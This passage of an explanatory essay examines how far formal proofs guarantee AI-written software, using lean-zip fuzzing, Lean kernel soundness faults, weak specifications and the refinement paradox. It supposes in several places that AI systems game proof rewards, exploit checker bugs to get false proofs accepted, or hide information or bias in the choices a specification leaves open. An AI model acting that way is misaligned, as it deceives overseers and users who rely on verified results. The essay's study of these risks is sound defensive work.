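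It is less clear how far this applies to programs written by AI systems, because the people who wrote CompCert, seL4 and the three distributed systems wanted them to work. In discussing Coq's bugs, Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately write code to exploit one, and consider it highly unlikely that anyone would exploit one by accident without noticing. This is a reasonable assumption about Leroy and his colleagues, but a hostile author could search for such a bug, and an author rewarded for every accepted proof might find one without hostile intent.

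Even an honest author can make a harmless gap in a formal description harmful. For several processors, CompCert's formal description of certain instructions omitted the fact that they overwrite a register. This did no damage, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers at the time. But a common compiler optimisation leaves a function's return address, where the processor continues after the function finishes, in one of them. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that if someone had added this optimisation for two of the processors, CompCert would have produced incorrect code while "all proofs would go through". An AI system that tries thousands of provable optimisations is more likely to hit such a case than a small team that adds a few each year.

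The published lists of assumptions help both attackers and reviewers. Gerwin Klein, who helped create the seL4 proof, said in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and that an attacker would have to look at the assumptions instead. Reviewers can concentrate on the assumptions too, which leaves them far less to read.

A verified program can still depend on its programmers' judgement, as IronFleet's handling of repeated requests shows. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet's developers made the server recognise repeats and ignore them. Without this feature, a client that asks the server once to add 1 to a counter may find that the counter has gone up by 2. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification omitted it and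 did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove. They had written it anyway because they understood what a server is for. An AI system that worked only from the specification would have had no reason to include it.

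## What testing has found in AI-written verified programs

Almost all the known bugs in CompCert, which people wrote, lie outside its proofs. Testing lean-zip can help show whether the same is true of a program written by AI. lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean, with a proof that decompression recovers the original data. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had another AI agent try to break it.

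### The theorem about lean-zip

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the project with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which had no special training in proving theorems. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, which passed the original library's tests. The theorems and their proofs came next. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it always agrees with the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura described the project in February.

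For a sequence of bytes d and a compression level ℓ, a setting that trades speed against file size, the main theorem is:

|d| < 2^30 ⇒ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok d

Claude proved that compressing less than one gigabyte of data into the zlib format, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data without an error. Claude also proved this for gzip files and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip share.

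The one-gigabyte limit comes from the proof, not from the compression format. Claude's proof used "fuel", a counter that runs down as a computation proceeds and so guarantees that it ends, and one gigabyte was a limit at which the proof worked. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. By June 2026, when Lean's developers showed the theorem in a talk, it had a different limit:

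|d| ≤ m ⇒ decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = ok d

Here m is a maximum output size that the decompressor receives along with the file. The theorem applies to a five-gigabyte file if the user sets m high enough.

Both versions of the theorem cover only files that lean-zip has compressed, so neither guarantees how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file.

### Gopinathan's test

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, many malformed, and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes how a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip over a weekend. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early. Gopinathan also removed the optional links to the original C library, so that only Lean code remained.

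The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and file extraction from ZIP and tar archives. It added tools that detect illegal uses of memory, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, the agent found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. Four inputs crashed the program, and the agent traced two faults.

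The more serious fault was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime library, which every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and stores the sum as a 64-bit number, which cannot exceed 2^64 − 1. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows the program to read up to n bytes into them, and data that doesn't fit overwrites neighbouring memory. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow. Every version of Lean up to that time had the fault, and a repair was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

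The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file records the length of each compressed item, and the reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking that length against the file's size. Another 156-byte file, with a stated length of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip command checks the length first.

The proof covered neither fault. There are no theorems about the archive reader, even in the full version of lean-zip. Only the parts that compress and decompress are verified, although Gopinathan calls the code in the test "purely the verified code". The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so a Lean proof about an array of bytes assumes that the runtime stores the array correctly. Gopinathan compares the result with Csmith's tests of CompCert, which found bugs in the unproved front end but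 none in the proved optimisations.

Both faults began with a check missing from the archive reader, which did not reject stated lengths greater than the size of the file. If it had, the malicious file could not have reached the overflow in the runtime. A specification that required this check would have protected lean-zip from both faults, although other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

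### Whether the proof explains the clean result

The absence of memory errors is impressive for a compression library. People have used and inspected the original zlib's C code for decades, yet the zlib home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists several security fixes from 2026. One fixed a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

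The round-trip theorem does not cover malicious files, so it can't explain why lean-zip handled them safely. Much of that safety probably comes from the Lean language. A C program that reads past the end of an array may return whatever is in memory there. Lean can require a proof that the array position exists before it accepts the code, and otherwise the program checks the position when it runs. The agent, which didn't know about the theorems, also credited Lean's type system when it called lean-zip "one of the most memory-safe codebases" it had analysed.

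A fairer comparison would be with an unverified version of zlib in another memory-safe language, such as Rust. If that version also survived 19 hours of fuzzing, the test would provide little evidence about the value of the proofs. The agent's tools checked for crashes and misuse of memory, so they would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong data without reporting an error. The theorem rules out that error for files that lean-zip has compressed, so the test and the proof mostly covered different risks.

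The tester and the author were also both Claude agents. If models from one company tend to overlook the same things, the tester may have missed some of the author's mistakes.

### A string operation with two meanings

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the logical definition of one of Lean's basic operations, which copies part of a string, did not match the native code that replaces it in compiled programs. Given a request for one byte at a position astronomically far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string.

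Suppose a server holds a confidential document, and a program sends users the parts they are allowed to read. The program's author proves that a request for text beyond the end of the document always gets an empty reply. This is true under the logical definition of the string operation, and every proof checker should accept it. But if the program passes the requested position straight to that operation, the running program sends the whole document to a user who asks for an extremely high position.

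Trail of Bits did not report a real program with this weakness. Normal use would hardly ever trigger it, because no real text is that long. But an attacker who can choose the position could trigger it, just as the author of a malicious ZIP file can choose the length the file claims. Lean's own library contained a real example of a proved function that behaves differently when it runs, whereas Monniaux and Boulmé had to construct theirs.

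The kernel reasoned correctly from the logical definition. But Lean also lets a proof use the result of running compiled code as a step, and such a proof depends on the compiler and runtime as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits used this feature to turn the two conflicting answers into a contradiction, which made Lean accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind each theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom showing that the proof relied on compiled code.

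Someone who wants only reliable theorems can therefore reject every proof that depends on that axiom. This doesn't protect people who run the program, because the compiled program uses the native code whether or not the proof did.

Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report, and within five days they had made the two versions of the operation agree. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September. All earlier stable versions had the mismatch.

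### False proofs that the kernel accepted

In the example of the confidential document, the theorem is true but the running program violates it. A fault in the proof kernel can be worse, because it lets a false theorem through. The program might then send the whole document in reply to every request, even by its logical definition, despite an accepted proof that it never sends the whole document. A second proof checker may catch a false proof, but it can't catch the fault in the string operation, because the proof there is valid. Finding that kind of fault requires examining or testing the compiled code.

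Lean's developers fixed two kernel faults of this kind in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs in isolation, was not vulnerable.

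The second became public after Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture says that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) recounts that both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted the disproof.

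*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes at length from the Lean developers' explanation of how this happened. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. nanoda, which is written in Rust, did check that part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated fault. Because of these two faults, both the kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof. Someone else had already reported nanoda's fault, and its developer had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the report.

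Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix within an hour. According to that day's release notes, the fault also affected comparator users, and anyone who checks untrusted proofs should update nanoda as well.

The developers then searched the kernel more thoroughly. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed five definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Two could have led someone who used comparator without an additional checker to accept a false proof. The September release blocked three more ways to produce a false proof, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

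| Fault | How other checkers fared |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (July) | nanoda did not have this fault, but an old version had another; Lean4Lean had the same fault |
| Comparison results that depended on earlier comparisons (September) | nanoda rejected both false proofs that an AI agent built |
| A missing check on whether an expression is a proposition (September) | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean does not have the fault |
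| An overflowing counter in Lean's runtime (September) | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

Independent checkers helped, but they were not fully independent. Lean4Lean had the July fault because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. It also shares the kernel's runtime because it is written in Lean. nanoda has its own code and is written in a different language, but it still accepted one of the September proofs. A second checker protects users best when its author has not copied the first one's reasoning and users keep both up to date.

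The overflowing counter also makes it harder to distinguish a false proof from a true proof about a program that behaves differently when run, because the kernel, which checks proofs, is itself a program. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially made input could corrupt the kernel as it ran and make it accept a false statement.

Besides repairing individual faults, the developers made the kernel check rules that it had previously generated and trusted. They also limited the size of the numbers it will compute and required a newer version of an arithmetic library whose older versions could produce wrong results. Another fault is still possible. According to Machine Logic, soundness bugs have been found in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which was used for the seL4 proofs. Kumar's company uses Candle, a proof checker that itself has a correctness proof,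 and Carneiro and others are working towards a correctness proof for Lean4Lean.

### How much one tested program can show

The number of executions in Gopinathan's test may be strong evidence that the verified code is reliable in ordinary use. Suppose the fuzzers had chosen their inputs at random from those that users will supply. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs would be (1 − p)^N. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so no failures in 105,823,818 runs would suggest a rate below roughly 1 in 35 million. The bound for the verified code alone would be higher, because some of the runs tested the archive reader.

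Only 24 of the 18 billion billion values that n can take make the runtime's sum wrap around, so a random search would almost certainly have missed the overflow. The agent found it by deliberately trying extreme values, as fuzzers and people who write attack files do. The test could have missed a flaw that depended on an ordinary value.

lean-zip is also an easy case. De Moura describes zlib as a sequential algorithm with a clear published standard, and simpler than a database or a distributed system. The three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had most of their bugs in the code connecting them to networks and disks, and lean-zip has little such code beyond its archive reader.

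More programs of this kind are appearing, though not all are available for testing. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (July 2026) described a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder works through a table of states, and language models proved four properties of the function that builds the table. One is that every step leads to a valid entry. Another is that, for each symbol in use, exactly one of its entries can lead to any given next state. A fast decoder relies on facts like these without checking them. The proofs took about 20 minutes, although the models first had to change the function to make its properties easier to prove.

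These theorems are about the table and do not prove that the decoder recovers the original file. The decoder's code is unpublished, so nobody else can attack it as Gopinathan attacked lean-zip. The decoder also runs ten times slower than the standard zstd program, which gives people a reason to replace parts of such decoders with faster code that the proof does not cover.

None of this work tested programs whose author was trying to deceive users. Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in lean-zip, so finding no hidden flaw there is little evidence about what a hostile author could hide. The kernel faults are more relevant, because AI systems helped find both July faults and all three September faults. A model that can find such a fault could also use it to get a false proof accepted.

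Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof will, within a year, pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion before anyone finds a flaw. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), Max predicts that this will happen. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem. He expects companies to train models by rewarding accepted proofs, and such training has often taught models to cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel faults on request or came across some while cheating in training.

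Thomas, who writes Lean tools for a living, also expects more soundness faults but is betting against Max. He thinks false proofs are easy to expose, because experts can inspect them in many ways and a trick that fools the kernel will usually fail another check. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source text would produce an error message. He worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof.

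Thomas's argument is convincing for famous conjectures, because experts will closely check any claim to have settled one. A proof that a compression library works doesn't attract that kind of attention. If it were false, users would see no surprising result to make them suspicious, and they might never open the proof file.

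## What a specification can get wrong or leave open

Even if the proof checker and the machine work perfectly, a proof guarantees only that the program does what its specification requires. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what its users want. Some specifications allow wrong results. Others allow only right results but permit several, so whoever writes the program can choose among them.

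### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that puts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The obvious specification requires every number in the result to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. Further conditions rule out more of these useless programs:

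| Conditions on the result | A useless program that meets them | Its result for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | Nothing |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Replace every number with 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, the same length and the same values | Keep one copy of each value and fill the gaps with the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, with each value as often as in the input | None | Only 1, 3, 3 is possible |

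The condition in the last row requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny it takes one line, `ensures multiset(result) == multiset(input)`. A multiset records how many copies of each value a collection contains, but not the order of the values.

Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that had trivial solutions. One described a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but a program that returned an empty list satisfied it. The specification required two statements to be either both true or both false, and both are false for the empty list.

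Preconditions can be wrong too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a specification that a language model wrote for changeCase, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition covers only lower-case letters and accepts any capital as the result, so "a" could become "Q". The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification, and it also accepts one that requires nothing.

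A specification lets wrong programs pass if its postcondition is too weak or its precondition is too strong. The proof ignores every input that the precondition excludes, so if no input satisfies the precondition, every program has a valid proof. A postcondition that is too strong makes correct programs fail verification, which wastes effort but puts no bad program into use.

### A compressor that compresses nothing

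lean-zip's main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. A "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that does the same, also satisfies this round-trip condition.

No compressor could meet an extra condition that the compressed file must always be shorter than the original. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would compress to the same file, and the decompressor could not return both. A weaker condition might allow the compressed file to be a few bytes longer than the original, but the compressor that changes nothing would pass again. A workable specification could require the compressed file to be no larger than the output of some existing compressor.

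The lean-zip theorems quoted in the previous section cover three file formats, but each relates lean-zip's compressor to its own decompressor. The planned theorem about a faster version also relates one part of lean-zip to another. None of these theorems requires the files to be small or readable by other software. The evidence that lean-zip handles the real format is de Moura's report that its readable version passed the original zlib's tests. A theorem could replace those tests only if it compared lean-zip's files with a definition of the format independent of lean-zip's code.

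### How often specifications are wrong

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and judged 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed these findings one by one and accepted them all.

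In 48 of the 80 tasks, the author had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function has to return the largest element of a list if the list is not empty. With "and", the specification requires the list not to be empty, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list. Most of the remaining errors were in meaning, usually because the author had misread the task's description.

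Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. The agents succeeded more often when the error had weakened the specification. Attempts to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

The agents wrote better specifications than those in CLEVER. With some guidance, Claude produced an acceptable one for 157 of the 161 tasks. However, the tasks were short, standard exercises, and the agents judged the specifications themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. Weaker models do much worse even on small pieces of a specification. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, added conditions to correct programs. The model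 scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for conditions that held in the correct program, and only 0.26 for conditions strong enough to reject faulty versions. A typical weak condition is that a list's length is at least zero.

Some systems report programs as verified even when the programs have hardly any specification. *Verified but Vacuous* used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier experiment in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs would finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that their results were right. The example in the original system's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have copied that style, so the figures are better evidence of how researchers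 count verified programs than of what the model can do.

The researchers' own system requires at least one postcondition of each component to refer to a separate specification, which a model also writes. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications may be one cause, but faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny into Rust could also explain some failures. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark, 781 had specifications that failed further checks.

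A model that reads a program before specifying it may copy the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect C programs. Only about a quarter of these programs received a valid specification that matched the requirements. Many of the others still caused the incorrect program to fail verification. When an incorrect program passed, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, produced 38 misled specifications and 25 weak ones across two groups of cases. This is a good reason to settle the specification before anyone writes the program.

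When one system writes the specification, the program and the proof, a failure is also hard to diagnose because, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out, any of the three may be at fault. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore uses 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python to score separately whether the specification covers the requirements and whether the verifier accepts the program. This exposed failures that checking a program only against its own specification can miss.

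### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. Post2Exe, the main check that the 535 specifications passed, turns a postcondition into a small program and gives it examples of right and wrong outputs. A good postcondition accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. For a function that returns the largest of 5, 3 and 7, a postcondition that only forbids negative results would fail the check because it would accept 0. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports a benchmark in which running specifications this way caught errors that a language model acting as judge missed.

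Another method makes small changes to the program and measures the share of altered versions that the specification rejects. For changeCase, the model's specification scores 0.36 and an exact one scores 0.94. But a specification that requires nothing scores 0.09 instead of 0, because the verifier could not prove a range check in one altered version. The score can rank specifications, as *Spec-Harness* notes, but it does not show what to repair.

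Two people or models can also write specifications independently and try to prove them equivalent. CLEVER scores models in this way. For specifications P and Q, a model has to prove this for every program f:

(for every x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for every x, Q(f, x))

If each specification is impossible to satisfy for at least one input, no program satisfies either one, so the two are equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences that were true only for this reason. The method can also reject good specifications. In 13 tasks, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the model chose a different one from CLEVER. The readings most often differed on edge cases.

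A more direct test is to write a program from the specification alone. Sosso and colleagues had agents do this with specifications the agents had written themselves, and found contradictory and overly weak ones that the equivalence check had missed. *AfterVibe* applies the same idea to specifications in ordinary language, and counts one as correct if a model can use it to recreate code that behaves like the original. A stricter version would ask a second AI system for the most useless program that still has a valid proof. In the sorting example, that system should quickly find a program that always returns the empty list.

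All these methods require someone to know the right result in enough cases, and no test covers a requirement that nobody thought of. *AxDafny* (2026), which presents an agent for writing verified Dafny programs, warns that such tools can create misplaced confidence when a specification does not match what the user meant.

### When a specification permits several results

A specification can be free of mistakes and still leave choices open. Refinement, the relation proved for CompCert and seL4, allows this. If Beh(S) is the set of behaviours that a specification S permits, and Beh(C) the set that a program C can show, then C refines S when:

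Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S)

Refinement preserves every requirement that applies to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must never write to the network after reading a file. If no run permitted by the specification does this, no run of the program does either, because every run of the program is permitted.

Secrecy is different. Suppose a computer holds a secret bit h, and the specification lets the program output either 0 or 1:

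| Secret bit | Output | Permitted by the specification | Possible in a program that outputs h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. The output then need not reveal the secret. But a program that always outputs the secret refines this specification, because the specification permits both of its possible outputs. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. In a talk on seL4, Murray and colleagues illustrated it with two lines of code, one that sets a visible bit to 0 or 1 and one that copies the secret into it.

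### Why secrecy concerns pairs of runs

Nobody can detect this leak from a single run. An output of 1 when the secret is 1 is harmless if the program would also have output 1 for a secret of 0. Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider sees. For a program C that receives a public input p and a secret input h, and whose output is public, it means that for all p, h₁ and h₂:

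C(p, h₁) = C(p, h₂)

This equation compares two runs, whereas an ordinary property classifies each run on its own as acceptable or unacceptable. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Refinement can remove runs from that set, so it is guaranteed to preserve a hyperproperty only if every subset of a set that satisfies the hyperproperty also satisfies it.

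Whether refinement preserves secrecy therefore depends on how secrecy is defined. A lenient definition requires the same outputs to be possible whatever the secret is. The specification in the table satisfies this definition, but a program that drops the two middle rows does not. A strict definition requires any two runs with the same public input to have the same public output. Refinement preserves strict secrecy because it only removes runs, and the remaining runs still agree. But the specification in the table violates the strict definition, since it permits two different outputs for the same public input. A specification that guarantees secrecy this way cannot leave open any choice that affects the public output.

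The strict definition is also practical to check, because an engineer can join two copies of a program, each with its own variables, and use an ordinary verifier to prove that equal public inputs always lead to equal public outputs.

The problem also arises with requirements other than secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider also discuss a limit of one second on the average response time over all runs. A specification might meet that limit by permitting many fast runs and a few slow ones. A program that has only the slow runs would refine the specification but exceed the limit.

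A program with an ordinary proof that it meets its postcondition can still reveal more than its specification does. Some researchers have changed the definition of refinement to address this. Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, proposed a definition under which an implementation must reveal no more than its specification does. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* has developed another approach, called pop-refinement.

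### How much a program can convey through its choices

A company has ten staff records with names, departments and salaries. A program sorts them by department, and the company then removes the salaries and publishes the list. The specification requires the departments to be in alphabetical order and every record to appear exactly once. If all ten people work in the same department, it permits every possible order:

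10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

The program can convey log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits of information, for example about the salaries, by choosing one of these orders. If it could also read a 128-bit encryption key, it could encode the key in six such lists, because (10!)^6 is greater than 2^128. Someone who knew the encoding could then recover the key from the published names, even though every list would be correctly sorted.

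How much freedom the program has depends on the data. With five departments of two people each, the specification permits 2^5 = 32 orders, so the program's choice of order can convey 5 bits. With ten departments of one person each, the specification permits only one order.

A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in the order in which they arrived. If the specification requires this, it permits exactly one output for each input. The program's running time could still depend on the salaries. Also, if the payroll system supplies the records from the highest salary to the lowest, the output reveals that ranking within each department. Listing the people in each department alphabetically would hide the ranking and still permit only one output, as long as no two of them have the same name.

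### How seL4's developers removed the visible choices

The seL4 team faced the refinement paradox when it set out to prove confidentiality for the abstract specification and carry the result over to the C code. The result carries over only under a strict definition of secrecy, so the specification could not leave open any choice that a program running on the kernel might notice.

According to *seL4*, the C code sometimes made a visible decision using data that the abstract specification omitted. The specification therefore left these decisions open, and they showed up as possible leaks in the attempted proof. The team added enough detail to the specification to settle them, then had to repair the existing proofs that the C code refines the specification and that programs cannot change data without permission.

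This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the confidentiality proof itself took 26. The remaining two went into a new scheduler that gives each partition its turn on a fixed timetable. The specification still leaves some choices open, such as how the kernel numbers certain internal objects, but the proof shows that the outcome is never visible to programs.

Adding an assumption was sometimes a better solution than adding detail. seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a program that gives up its own permission might find out whether a program in another partition still has one. The team kept this behaviour but added the assumption that whoever configures the system stores a spare copy, where no program can reach it, of every permission that crosses between partitions. No program can then remove the last copy.

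This work covers only what the specification describes. A processor register that the kernel never reads or clears could still carry information from one partition to another, and so could timing.

### Questions with only one acceptable answer

Ammann suggests applying the same remedy to every answer by having an AI system prove that its solution is unique. People can often turn a question with many answers into a question with one by adding a rule for choosing, such as taking the shortest solution and, if several are equally short, the first of those in dictionary order.

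An AI system can still convey one bit per question by choosing whether to answer or decline, so over 100 questions it can convey up to 100 bits. It might also steer people by refusing to answer until they ask something more useful to it. They can limit this by deciding in advance which question will follow an answer and which will follow a refusal.

A rule that the AI system must prove its program is the shortest one that meets the specification takes a lot of computation to satisfy, because the system has to show that every shorter program fails. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so the system may be unable to prove that its program is the shortest even when it is. A very short program may also be too slow to use.

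It is much easier to specify the program's outputs exactly and leave its text open. Ye, Ghai and colleagues used existing functions as specifications, which works when there is already a program that always gives the desired output. The new program can still differ from the existing one in running time and memory use, and its text can convey information to anyone who reads it.

Some tasks require unpredictable outputs. A website's session numbers, for example, must be hard to guess, because an attacker who guesses one can impersonate a user. If the specification only requires a number that is not already in use, the program can hide information in its choice. To prevent this, the developers could take a random number from a source they trust and require the program to use exactly that number. The input then determines the output, but outsiders still can't predict it.

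Many other tasks, such as planning a train timetable or laying out a web page, have many good answers. People would have to rank all of these answers before an AI system could prove that one is best. They would lose much of the benefit of delegating the work, because they would have to decide every detail themselves.

### Careless authors and authors with their own aims

An author who makes mistakes but is trying to do the job often makes up for a weak specification. IronFleet's developers handled repeated messages although their specification didn't require it, and the 781 Rust programs mentioned above passed their tests despite inadequate specifications. An AI system trained only to get proofs accepted has less reason to do this. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, returning an empty list satisfies it and is easier than sorting. A weak specification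 is therefore dangerous even if the author has no aim beyond passing the check.

The freedom to choose among correct outputs matters less with such an author. An ordinary sorting method usually leaves equal records in an order unrelated to anyone's secrets. But a programmer who breaks ties by comparing whole records might include the salary by accident, and the published list would then reveal which of two tied people earns more.

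An author with aims of its own could use any choice the specification leaves open to further them. It could encrypt the hidden message so that the order of names looked random to anyone without the key. It could also benefit without hiding a message. For example, a program that ranks suppliers by price could always put a favoured company first among those with equal prices. Ordinary tests would accept all these outputs because they are correct. The studies of specification quality described above would have missed them for the same reason, so they provide no evidence about whether AI systems use permitted choices in this way.

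It is possible to protect a particular secret without removing every choice the specification leaves open. If the company deletes the salaries before sorting, and the order in which the records arrive does not depend on the salaries, the program cannot reveal them through the order of the names. This protects the salaries even if the specification still permits all 3,628,800 orders, but it does not stop the program from favouring a supplier.

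## What a correct program can do once it is connected to the world

A program with a valid proof may still surprise people, depending on what they connect it to, even if the machine runs it exactly as the proof assumes and the specification matches what its writers intended. People can use an AI system's proved work in at least six ways, ranging from a proof they delete after checking it to a program that makes plans for other machines to carry out.

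### A proof that people discard and a program that they only read

A company wants to know whether anyone could break its encryption method within a day. An AI system submits a proof that someone could, a checker accepts it, and the company deletes the proof unread. This is much like the design Bob accepted in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The only change is that the company now knows the answer. It may replace the method at great expense, but people make that decision, and the checker ensures that they aren't acting on a false theorem.

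Now suppose the AI system sends an attack program, with a proof that it recovers any key. Engineers who read the program but never run it can learn a technique that nobody knew, and they can pass it on. The proof tells them what the program would output. It tells them nothing about the comments beside the code, because verifiers skip comments. One of these might claim that the program needs administrator rights, and the proof would be valid whether or not that was true. Still, the readers have only a novel answer, which they can doubt, test or put aside. (They do have to read the file and not build it, since building a Lean file already runs code.)

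### A pure function inside a larger system

A pure function computes an output from its inputs and does nothing else. It doesn't read files, send messages or keep records. The functions that Ye, Ghai and colleagues had AI agents speed up were pure. A pure function affects the world mainly through the program that calls it, which may print the result or use it to set the dose of a drug. A proof about the function limits its result, but doesn't cover how the calling program uses that result.

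De Moura expects verified parts to make large systems much more reliable. Two parts that pass their own tests may still fail together, but he argues that if each part has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". Suppose that every output y of a function f satisfies a condition Q, and that a function g works correctly on every input that satisfies a condition P. Engineers can then connect f to g without looking inside either, as long as they can prove for every y:

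Q(y) ⇒ P(y)

This guarantee covers only what the conditions mention. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter when it entered the Martian atmosphere on too low a path. A ground software file had supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones (Leveson, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*). Engineers could have proved that the program producing the file and the program reading it fitted together if P and Q had described the data only as numbers. Including the units in the conditions would have made the proof fail and exposed the mismatch before launch. The accident therefore supports de Moura's case for shared specifications, but they would catch such an error only if somebody thought to include the units.

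Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents and found that in most of them the components had met their specifications, but their combined behavior was disastrous. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers both received the same unexpected input and shut themselves down, as designed. Shutting down is sensible when one computer has a random hardware fault and the other can take over, but these two ran the same software and so stopped for the same reason. A proof that each computer shut down correctly would not have helped, because the rocket needed at least one of them to keep working.

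### A program with access to files and a network

A program that can use files and a network can delete records or send messages itself, without a caller acting on its results, and the effects remain after it finishes. A proof about only its return value would still hold if the program correctly counted the files in a folder and then deleted them all.

To prevent this, the specification has to cover the program's actions. Lean's developers presented a small example in a talk, using a miniature language in which every run produces a list of events. Each event is an input, written IN, or an output, written OUT. Andres Erbsen of Google had devised a test program that reads a number v and does some arithmetic that leaves v in a variable called a. Its specification has three conditions:

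- The memory is the same afterwards as before.
- The complete list of events is [IN v].
- The variable a contains v.

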